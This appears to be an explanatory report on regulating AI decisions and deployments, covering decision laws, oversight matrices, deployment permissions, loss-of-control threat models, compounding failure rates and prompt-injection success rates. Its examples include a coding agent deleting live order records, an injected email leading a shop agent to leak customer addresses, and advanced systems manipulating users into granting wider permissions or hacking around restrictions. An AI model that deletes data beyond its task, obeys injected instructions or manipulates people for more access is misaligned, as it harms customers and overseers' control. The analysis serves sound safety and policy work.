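| Colorado | More than a trivial factor, and it affects the outcome | Access, selection, pay or important terms in seven fields |
| California | It replaces a human, or the human's review is not genuine | Provision or denial of services or opportunities in five fields |
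| New York City | It outweighs every other criterion, or can overrule them | Hiring or promotion |

Few employers in New York seem to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered and need not publish its reasons. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

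A threshold based on influence is hard for outsiders to verify, wherever lawmakers set it. Nobody outside a hiring meeting can see how much weight the participants gave a score, whereas an outsider who knows how many chips a company has can roughly check its training compute. Colorado's presumption helps because it starts from facts that leave a record, which are what the software produced, who opened that output and what happened to the applicant.

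### The same lending model, used twice

Laws like these either cover a decision or don't. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) instead grades decisions on a matrix adapted from a 2018 engineering standard. One axis is the system's influence, meaning how much its output counts relative to other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which combines the severity and likelihood of harm with whether anyone would notice the error in time.

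| | Minor consequence | Moderate consequence | Grave consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight influence | Low risk | Low to medium risk | Medium risk |
| Moderate influence | Low to medium risk | Medium risk | Medium to high risk |
| Strong influence | Medium risk | Medium to high risk | High risk |

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applicants. In the first year, loan officers read every application and treat the score as one factor among many. The model's influence on the decision is low and the consequence of the decision is high, so the risk is medium. Kandikatla and Radeljić would have a person approve each output before the bank acts on it, which the officers already do.

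In the second year, the bank dismisses the officers and automatically refuses everyone who scores below 600. The model is the same, but its influence is now high and so is the risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić's own bank-loan example gets the same rating, and they want a loan officer or risk manager to make the final decision and be able to pause the system. To follow this advice, the bank would have to rehire its officers. If they used their authority properly, the model's influence would fall and the risk would return to medium.

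The legal position also changes, leaving aside exemptions for banks that other laws already regulate. In the first year, neither Article 22 nor California's rules would apply if the officers did their job. Colorado's presumption would apply whenever an officer refused someone with a poor score, though the bank might rebut it. In the second year, all three laws would cover the refusals.

A model can gain influence over decisions while the number of mistakes falls. Suppose 1,000 applicants would in fact repay, and the model gives 50 of them a score below 600. In the first year the officers approve 40 of those 50, but they also refuse 60 people whom the model rated well. The bank wrongly refuses 70 people, and the model contributed to at most ten of those refusals. In the second year the bank wrongly refuses 50 people, all because of the model. The harm traceable to the model has risen at least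 fivefold, while the number of people harmed has fallen by 20. The matrix tracks the harm traceable to the model, but a bank or regulator that cares about applicants should look at both figures.

Colorado's law has a similar blind spot. The 60 people whom officers refused against the model's advice would not benefit from the presumption, because the outcome was inconsistent with the score. They have lost the same loan as the other ten. (US credit law separately requires lenders to give reasons for refusals.)

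The matrix also lets influence and consequence offset each other. Scoring each from one to three and adding the scores would produce the same ratings, so a fully automated decision about something minor is rated the same as a slight influence on something grave. The laws do not let one make up for the other. If software alone decides which day a customer gets her sofa, the matrix rates the risk as medium, but none of the four laws applies because the effect is too small.

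### Individual rights and group error rates

Unlike a training run, a decision affects an identifiable person, who can get a notice, an explanation and sometimes an appeal. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how specific the explanation can be. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant double the usual deposit because software has predicted that she will damage the property. The landlord would have to tell her that she scored 82 out of 100 and that the score came from her rental history and credit score. An explanation that cited only a business's "internal standards" would be inadequate.

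Under Colorado's law, a person can have inaccurate data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. To challenge those, she can ask for a human to review the decision. The business must offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. California requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out before the decision or an appeal to a person afterwards, with some exceptions.

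A person can't sue under Colorado's law if a business ignores her, because the act creates no new private right of action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must first give a business 60 days to correct any violation that can be fixed.

Decisions of the same kind are also easy to compare. Suppose the lending model wrongly refuses 10% of the creditworthy applicants in one ethnic group and 20% in another. A refused applicant from the second group cannot tell from her letter that anything is wrong, since the model makes mistakes in both groups and the reasons the letter gives may look ordinary. If the bank brought the second group's rate down to 10%, half of the people it now wrongly refuses in that group would get their loans, but nobody could say which half. The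 bias is a property of the whole set of decisions and may not be detectable in any one of them.

Finding a difference in error rates between groups also takes many decisions. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 20% in another. With 20 creditworthy applicants in each group, it would wrongly refuse two and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, it would wrongly refuse 100 and 200, a difference that chance would be very unlikely to produce. A small employer that fills five jobs a year may never have enough data of its own.

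Lenders also rarely learn whether someone they refused would have repaid. It is much easier to compare how often each group is selected. New York's auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

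Individual rights and group statistics complement each other, but a law can provide one without the other. Colorado's legislators kept individuals' rights to notice and appeal but removed the general duty to prevent discrimination. A rejected applicant can still use existing discrimination law, but she may first need figures on how other applicants fared. New York's legislators required employers to publish such figures but gave them so much room to decide whether the law covered them that few have published any.

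### Agents and the decisions nobody made

Decision-based laws work best when software produces one output about one person and somebody acts on it. An agent may take thousands of steps to finish a task, and often none of them legally counts as a decision about anyone.

Regulating by decision covers some agent work reasonably well. Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes an "action", so an agent that ends someone's housing benefit is covered even if it never produces a score. It is harder to find where an agent went wrong. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that takes about 300 steps to renew each claim. At step 40, the agent picks an old address from the file and sends a request for documents there. It gets no answer and closes the claim at step 290. The office then tells the claimant that it stopped her benefit because she did not send the documents, which is true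 but conceals the mistake. A human who reviewed the primary evidence might notice the address, but only if the claimant asked for a review and the evidence included the agent's log.

The reasoning in SCHUFA helps here because it allows an earlier step to count as the decision if a later step depends heavily on it. But a court that applied this reasoning to every step would have to treat the choice of an address as a legal decision, and with 300 steps per claim, the office could hardly give notice of each.

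Other agents fall outside these laws. If a coding agent deletes a company's order records while tidying a database, it hasn't made a decision about any customer's access to a job, a loan or a home. Colorado's exclusions, which include workflow management, customer service triage and activities relating to cybersecurity technology, cover much of what companies use agents for. These exclusions are sensible for a law about fair treatment, since a firm shouldn't have to send a notice every time software sorts its email.

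An agent may also harm people other than those it was dealing with. A customer who never gets her sofa because the order has vanished was not the subject of a decision, and neither was the supplier who loses the sale. A supplier that is a company would not count as a consumer anyway. Only the person a decision is about has the rights to an explanation and an appeal, so people harmed by accident get neither.

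One reply is to treat an agent's *authorisation points* as decisions. These are the moments when it needs permission for a significant action, such as paying money, deleting records or contacting a stranger. Kandikatla and Radeljić apply their matrix beyond decisions about people. For example, they would let software that predicts machine faults run under supervision, but would require human approval or control before it shut down production. A company could rate an agent's actions in the same way and require approval for those with serious consequences. The coding agent would then have had to stop before it deleted the records, and a named employee would have been responsible for allowing or refusing the deletion.

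Requiring human approval works if few actions need it. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and needs approval for 2% of them will produce 200 requests. At two minutes each, they would take one employee almost seven hours. If 20% needed approval, the company would have to hire ten people or let somebody approve requests without reading them. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Ben Green's findings that people are unable to perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies can legitimise faulty software. They also cite a warning that the human overseer may take the blame for a system she could not understand.

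Approving each significant step can also miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. In the email attack that gets the shop's agent to send out customers' addresses, an employee might reasonably approve each step on its own. She would need to see the whole sequence to notice the attack, which would mean supervising the task rather than individual decisions.

Authorisation points are still a good place to intervene, because a company can set them in advance and enforce them outside the model. They are less suitable for triggering legal rights, since an employee's approval gives the people affected no notice and no appeal. Companies also grant many permissions only once. When the furniture shop allowed its agent to pay refunds of up to $100 without review, the owner made one choice that covered all such refunds afterwards, as part of setting up the deployment.

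## What does the deployment add to the risk?

The furniture shop's $100 refund limit reduces the harm its agent can do, even though the model is unchanged. An organisation that uses an agent also decides who can give the agent instructions, what data it can read, what it may change, who checks its work and how staff can undo a mistake. The developer may never learn of these choices.

### One coding agent, two deployments

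Suppose the shop's engineers use the coding tool from the earlier example to remove duplicate records from the order database. They run 20 jobs a day, and the agent mistakes genuine orders for duplicates and deletes them in one of every 1,000 jobs. In one deployment, the agent works on an isolated copy of the database, while in the other it has write access to the live database, which the shop backs up once a day.

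| | Isolated test copy | Live database |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence the agent | Two engineers | Two engineers, and any customer who types a delivery note |
| Data | Invented customers | Real names, addresses and orders |
| Permissions | Change the copy; no internet access | Read, change and delete live records |
| Oversight | An engineer reads the result before using it | Nobody checks a command before it runs |
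| Reversal | Rebuild the copy in ten minutes | Restore yesterday's backup and lose up to a day's orders |
| Cost of one bad deletion | $20 | $48,000 |
| Expected loss per job | 2 cents | $48 |

The model makes the mistake equally often in both deployments, but the expected loss is 2,400 times higher on the live database. If the developer halved the error rate, the expected loss per job there would fall to $24. If the shop backed up the database every hour instead, it would lose at most an hour's orders, worth about $2,000, and the expected loss would fall to $2. An engineer who reviewed every deletion and caught nine errors in ten would reduce that to 20 cents. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If the agent's password also gives access to the backups, one bad command could delete both the orders and the backups.

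Backups can't undo a data leak. Engineers often want realistic test data, so they might fill the copy with real customer records while still calling the deployment a test. If they also gave the agent internet access to look up documentation, it could leak those records.

### How safety engineers define a context

Safety engineers assess a product in its *context of use*, meaning the task, the surroundings and the people it could hurt. This is more detailed than the EU AI Act's "intended purpose" because it includes on-site conditions that a provider may never have described. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can use. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance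 staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Engineers begin with a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and work back to the faults that could cause it. They also work forwards from the ways each part can fail to the effects on the whole system. They then add controls until no single failure can cause the hazard. On the shop's live database, one wrong command can lose a day's orders. With a human check and hourly backups, a loss that large would require a wrong command, a check that missed it and a backup failure.

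In many industries, the developer presents the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. A safety case for using the coding agent on the test copy would not justify connecting the agent to the live database.

Engineers also examine whether a system is safe when nothing fails. Suppose the shop tells the agent to delete the older of any two open orders with the same name and address. If a customer orders a table in March and chairs in May, the agent follows the instruction and deletes her table order. A test of the model's accuracy would not find this fault, because the fault is in the instruction.

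Engineers can analyse a component without knowing where it will be used. Car safety standards call such a component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues think such analysis is difficult in practice. One of them advised on a case involving an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to every wheel, to the rear axle only, or in several other arrangements. Analysing all of them was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer faces a much harder version of the same problem.

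McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of general-purpose models "upstream" safety and assessment in the context of use "downstream" safety. Upstream work covers a wider range of harms, including political manipulation, and deals with products that change faster and users can adapt. Downstream engineers have mostly dealt with physical injury but have had about 70 years to develop their methods. McDermid and colleagues want each group to use what the other knows, and to be able to trace a risk from the model to the application so that the right people take responsibility for it.

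One downstream idea that could help is *common mode failure*, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose the shop adds a second AI system to approve each deletion. If both systems use the same model, they may misread the same column name, and the second check will add little protection. Knowledge about the model is useful downstream too. If the developer knows its model tends to forget the start of long instructions, the shop needs to know this before it puts "never delete paid orders" on the first of 40 pages.

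### Affordances and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research (2025) offer a simpler way to review a deployment. *Loss of control* is broadly a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. The playbook concentrates on factors outside the model because researchers still have a limited understanding of how a model's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control.

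They divide these factors into three groups. The *deployment context* is the intended use and the environment. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and *permissions* are its authorisations to use them. The coding agent's connection to the database is an affordance, and its right to delete records is a permission.

To review the context, the shop would decide whether the deployment is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread. Stix and colleagues give critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples of high-stakes settings. An order database is none of these, but if the warehouse software reads it every night, a bad deletion could spread and cause the warehouse to send out the wrong goods.

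The shop would then check whether the agent needs each affordance. It may not need a live connection, because it could write and test a script on the copy and leave an engineer to run the script on the live database. If the shop decides the connection is necessary, it should consider every action the connection allows and grant the fewest permissions that will do the job. For example, the agent could have permission to mark records as duplicates but not to delete them, so that its mistakes would be easy to reverse.

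An AI system's permissions tend to grow over time. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen AI systems' access, and they warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. A review from the first week of a deployment may therefore be inaccurate a year later.

The shop's lost orders would be a "deviation", the mildest of Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control, the worst of which is human extinction. Restricting permissions is a more convincing defence against the mildest degree than against the more severe ones, because the restrictions are themselves software. A model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra could get around them, so what the deployment permits can't be assessed separately from what the model can do.

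### Is safety ever a property of the model?

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying a context. The essay is mainly about misuse. For example, a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or file, can look just like a normal message about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

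Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. This is a strong argument because a more intelligent or better-trained model would not solve the problem, since the user decides what information the model receives. If it has to guess, it will help some criminals and refuse some innocent people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already are.

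O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agreed that some safety measures belong in the system or the deployment, but argued that others belong in the model and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The best reason to work on the model is that many deployments share it. If a fault in the model affects all 60 deployments in the earlier example, the developer can repair it once. Otherwise, 60 organisations have to work around it, and some of them won't. Criminals who run their own deployments won't add safeguards against their own misuse.

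The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. They also discuss sexual images made without the subject's consent. A model has no way to verify consent, so by their reasoning safety depends on context here too. Yet in a later note to the essay they call a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off, unlike a refusal to write emails. They thus concede that it can make sense to intervene in the model even when safety isn't a property of the model. Whether it does depends on how much legitimate use the refusal would block and how bad the harm could be.

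Open-weight models give each side some support. Narayanan and Kapoor see the ability to monitor queries and later identify malicious users as a notable potential advantage of closed models. The developer of an open model has to act before publication, which supports O'Keefe's position. But users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing, and the remaining defences are then mostly outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

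Some researchers would judge an open model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing models and other technology. In 2024, they and others found that open models added little risk when used to automate the search for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to generate intimate images of people without their consent. The finding about software flaws needs checking again because the best models can now find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves.

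Agents also change the argument about tasks that look harmless out of context. In 2024, a chatbot might have received only a request for an email. If a criminal now asks one agent to write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords, the request reveals the whole plan and the model can refuse. The criminal can still split the work between three accounts, so refusals will stop careless criminals more often than careful ones.

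With accidents, the user has no reason to hide the context, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is weaker there. The coding agent's delete command is the same text on the test copy and the live database. A model that habitually checks which database it is connected to will be safer in both deployments. But the check will not help if an engineer has labelled the live database "test".

### Starting from the person harmed

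Another way to analyse a deployment is to start with someone who has suffered a loss and trace what contributed to it. Suppose a customer has paid for a bed, the coding agent deletes her order and the bed never arrives. The agent contributed to her loss, but so did the shop's decision to back up only once a day. The payment system also kept her money without checking that an order still existed, and the helpline wouldn't discuss the matter without an order number.

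Someone who began with the model would try to make it delete fewer genuine orders, while someone who began with the customer would find four places to intervene. The cheapest intervention might be to let the helpline accept a bank statement as proof of purchase. Making each component safer on its own can leave the harm in place, because harm often results from how software, staff and institutions interact. Starting with the customer also makes more people relevant to safety. The helpline staff know what happens to customers with missing orders, but the developer and the shop's engineers may never have asked them.

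The drawback is that somebody has to know what the harm looks like. For a new ability, such as breaking into hardened operating systems, there may be no victims to learn from yet. Capability tests are more useful in these cases, even though they leave out the social setting.

### The US government's list of its own uses

US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines an AI *use case* as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. A use case is close to a deployment, though it can cover many offices.

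For each use case, the agency describes the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its stage of development and whether it involves personal data. If the use is "high-impact" and fully deployed, the agency must also report on matters such as testing, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes and appeals.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 individual use cases in the 2025 inventory, up 105% from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) uses the same 2025 count but puts the increase at 69%, which implies a higher starting total of about 2,130 for 2024.

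Some of the growth came from a change in what agencies counted. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 after it started to include research and development uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, according to NASA's spokeswoman, the agency's actual use had not changed much. By Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. The count is therefore a poor measure of exposure, especially because a tool that ten scientists try once and a system that screens millions of benefit claims each count as one entry.

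Agencies classified 445 uses, about 12%, as high-impact. A use is high-impact if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, which leaves room for the same arguments about influence as New York City's hiring law. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but did not label high-impact in 2025. Nine of them were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision-making process at all.

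The required details are often missing too. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the mandatory information about how the agency manages risk. An outsider can learn from the inventory that a risky use exists but often can't tell whether anyone tested it.

OMB's reporting rules would reveal almost nothing about the coding agent. OMB lists 20 common uses, including "generating code using AI", that an agency can report once, however many of its offices have them. An agency that ran the agent on both a test copy and a live database could report both deployments in a single line, unless either use was high-impact. The form for individual reports also has no separate field for what a system has permission to change.

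### What deployers and regulators cannot see

OMB allows collective reports because listing every use of off-the-shelf AI products individually would be "impracticable". The problem is worse for the developer of a general-purpose product. If it had a million business customers and spent one hour reviewing each, it would need more than 500 people working for a year, and many customers would have changed their settings by the end. The developer could more realistically group deployments by features such as write access to live data or contact with strangers, assess each group, and examine only the most dangerous deployments individually.

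Customers know where and how they use a model, but not much about the model itself. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer describes a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The company can test the summaries with clinicians, but it can't easily identify weaknesses in the general-purpose model it builds on. The developer of that model can't anticipate every clinical use. A hospital can't work out from published capability scores how often the model will leave an allergy out of a summary.

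Some deployments, such as a developer's internal tests, have no customer. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models behind several cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 were still in development or testing. An internal test has data, permissions and oversight like any other deployment, but a register of commercial uses would not include it.

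### When only the downstream firm has to be safe

A legislature could make products less safe by putting all the safety duties on deployers and the firms that build applications, even though they know the context best. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They model a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology for one market.

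The developer moves first and brings the product to safety level b₀. The specialist then raises it to b₁. Revenue depends on the final level of safety, and each firm's costs rise with the square of its own contribution. In the simplest version:

developer's profit = δb₁ − b₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue. If the firms split the revenue equally, each gains 0.5 per unit of safety and stops investing when the next bit of safety would cost more than that. Each firm therefore contributes 0.25, and the final safety level is 0.50.

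Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The developer can then contribute nothing to safety and leave it all to the specialist, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit by complying. Without the rule, contributing nothing would have cut the developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.125, because the specialist would have added only 0.25.

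| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contribution | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Specialist's contribution | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

The fall in safety is small here, but with equal shares any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 also reduces safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.50 cannot reduce safety in this way. In Laufer and colleagues' worked case, the firms also renegotiate their shares after the rule takes effect. Safety again falls to 0.49, while the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both firms a share, some weak minimum on the specialist will reduce safety.

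Requirements on both firms can leave everyone better off. Without them, each firm pays the full cost of its own contribution but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both invest too little. They would gain by promising each other to invest more. Legal requirements make those promises credible, because without them the specialist, which moves last, would be tempted to break its promise.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that customers pay more for a safer product and that a unit of safety from one firm is a perfect substitute for a unit from the other. The second assumption fits the coding agent poorly, because better training can't restore a deleted database and a backup can't stop an AI model from leaking addresses. The economic model also leaves out lawsuits, which might discourage a developer from cutting its effort. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the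 economic model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

A minimum safety standard is weak if it is below the level firms would have reached anyway, and regulators rarely know that level. In a numerical example with one developer and three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a minimum for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three markets, while a minimum for the developer alone slightly improved it in all three. The EU's rules currently resemble the developer-only case, since duties on providers of general-purpose models are in force and most duties for high-risk systems are still postponed.

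## How do small failure rates add up?

The furniture shop's coding agent deleted genuine orders in one of every 1,000 jobs. At 20 jobs a day, the chance of at least one such deletion is about 2% in a day, 33% over 20 working days, and above 99% over a year of 250 working days. The same arithmetic applies to the actions within one job and, with important changes, to many copies of an agent running at once.

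### One task

Suppose each of an agent's actions fails harmfully with probability p, and one failure has no effect on the next. The agent completes a single action safely with probability 1 − p, and n actions safely with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of at least one harmful failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harmful failure (p) and a task takes 200 actions (n), the chance of at least one harmful failure is 1.98%, or about 20 in every 1,000 tasks. For short tasks, multiplying p by n gives nearly the same result. But for a task of 20,000 actions, multiplying gives 2, which can't be a probability, while the formula gives 86%.

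Most of an agent's mistakes don't belong in p, because something stops them before they do harm. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents and confirmed 9,595 "hallucinated" tool calls, about 8% of all actions in those runs. These were roughly calls that did not fit the real state of the agent's workspace. The software around the agents rejected 4,880 of them, and the other 4,715 failed when they ran. Setting p to 8% would wrongly imply that 92% of 30-action runs did harm.

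Recovery lowers p too. If a person or a program undoes nine of every ten harmful failures before anyone suffers, p falls to 1 in 100,000 and only two tasks in 1,000 go wrong. But recovery takes extra steps, which can also fail. In the *StateMirror* data, runs that did not solve the software problem averaged 30 actions, and successful runs averaged 16. These averages can't show whether longer runs created more opportunities for error or agents took more steps because they were already in trouble.

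Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-action task would include one or two of them. If failures were equally likely in every kind of action, and the shop could reverse everything else, only about 1.6 tasks in 10,000 would do permanent damage. This is probably too optimistic, because an irreversible action can make an earlier mistake permanent. For example, if an agent picks the wrong customer at step 40, the mistake can be undone until the agent emails her someone else's invoice at step 41.

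Failures within a task are also often linked. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found that coding agents can fall into loops, repeating the same action. Suppose the failure rate per action stays at 1 in 10,000, but failures always come in groups of ten within a task. A thousand tasks would still contain about 20 failures, but only about two tasks would have any. A customer would be less likely to suffer a failure but much worse off if she did. The tendency to loop varies between models. Qwen3-Coder-Plus never looped in its ordinary runs. Written reminders during the task reduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average number of failed actions by 5.7% to 12.8% among runs with at least one.

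To allow for linked failures, an analyst can replace p with pᵢ, the chance that action i fails if no earlier action has:

chance of at least one harmful failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is exact, but the analyst has to know how the risk changes as the task goes on.

### How many actions agents take

Real tasks vary too much in length for a single value of n to represent them. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The last column of the table applies the formula to its counts.

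| Session | Tool calls | Chance of a harmful failure if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25 | 0.25% |
| Average | 101 | 1.0% |
| 90th percentile | 176 | 1.7% |
| 99th percentile | 1,438 | 13% |

The percentages are somewhat too high, since many tool calls only read a file. The differences between sessions matter more than this overestimate. These figures imply that the longest 1% of sessions contain at least 14% of all calls and the shorter half contains at most 12%, so a tester who watches a few typical sessions will see little of the activity in which failures can occur.

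Sessions in a much larger sample seem to be shorter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges between the user and the agent. A request set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Requests from people who knew their subject well led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices.

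Users check fewer of these actions in advance as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

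This explanation is plausible, but interruptions are a fairly weak safeguard. If each turn has a 9% chance of an interruption, a session of four turns has a 31% chance of at least one. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of cases. In other cases the agent was too slow, for example, or the user already had what she needed.

People also supervise long tasks less closely. For customers' own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks and 73% overall. Claude classified the calls and could not see checks that customers carried out elsewhere. Anthropic also sampled tool calls rather than agents, so an agent that makes 1,000 calls has 1,000 times the weight of an agent that makes one.

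### Repeated attacks

Accidents happen at some rate, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Some developers now publish how often these attacks succeed after one attempt and after many, often in a *system card*, the document that describes a model's tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat reported the following figures for two older Anthropic models. The last column shows the rate calculated from the one-attempt figure with the compounding formula.

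| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

Success rose steeply with repetition, but less than the formula predicts. If attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth try. It rose more slowly probably because the rate for one attempt is an average over easy and hard targets. If attacks succeeded 47% of the time on one target in ten and never on the rest, the average would be 4.7%, but an attacker could never break more than 10% of the targets.

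The setting matters at least as much as the number of attempts. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. With a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result up to that point on a Gray Swan benchmark. In 129 test scenarios, no attack succeeded against browser agents that used Opus 5. But if the true success rate were 2.3% per scenario, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still show no successful attacks about one time in 20, so a company whose agents open a million web pages a day would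 want a much larger test.

Published rates can also have different denominators. When Anthropic tested browser agents, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported successes as a share of all attempts. The figure for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%. In a hypothetical test with 25 environments and 100 attempts in each, that rate would mean 35 successes. The attacker would have broken into 4% of the environments if all 35 were in the same one, and 100% if there was at least one in each.

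### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate what will happen at the larger scale.

Jones and colleagues started with the *elicitation probability* of each test query, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request in a test and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying the next time. They estimated these chances from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or by sampling many answers to the same query. They then extrapolated from the ten highest to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

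The extrapolation converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Statistical theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the score of the worst query among n rises almost linearly with log n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. Between these two thresholds, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the relationship is linear, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have about a 0.2% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably not have seen the behaviour at all.

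Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

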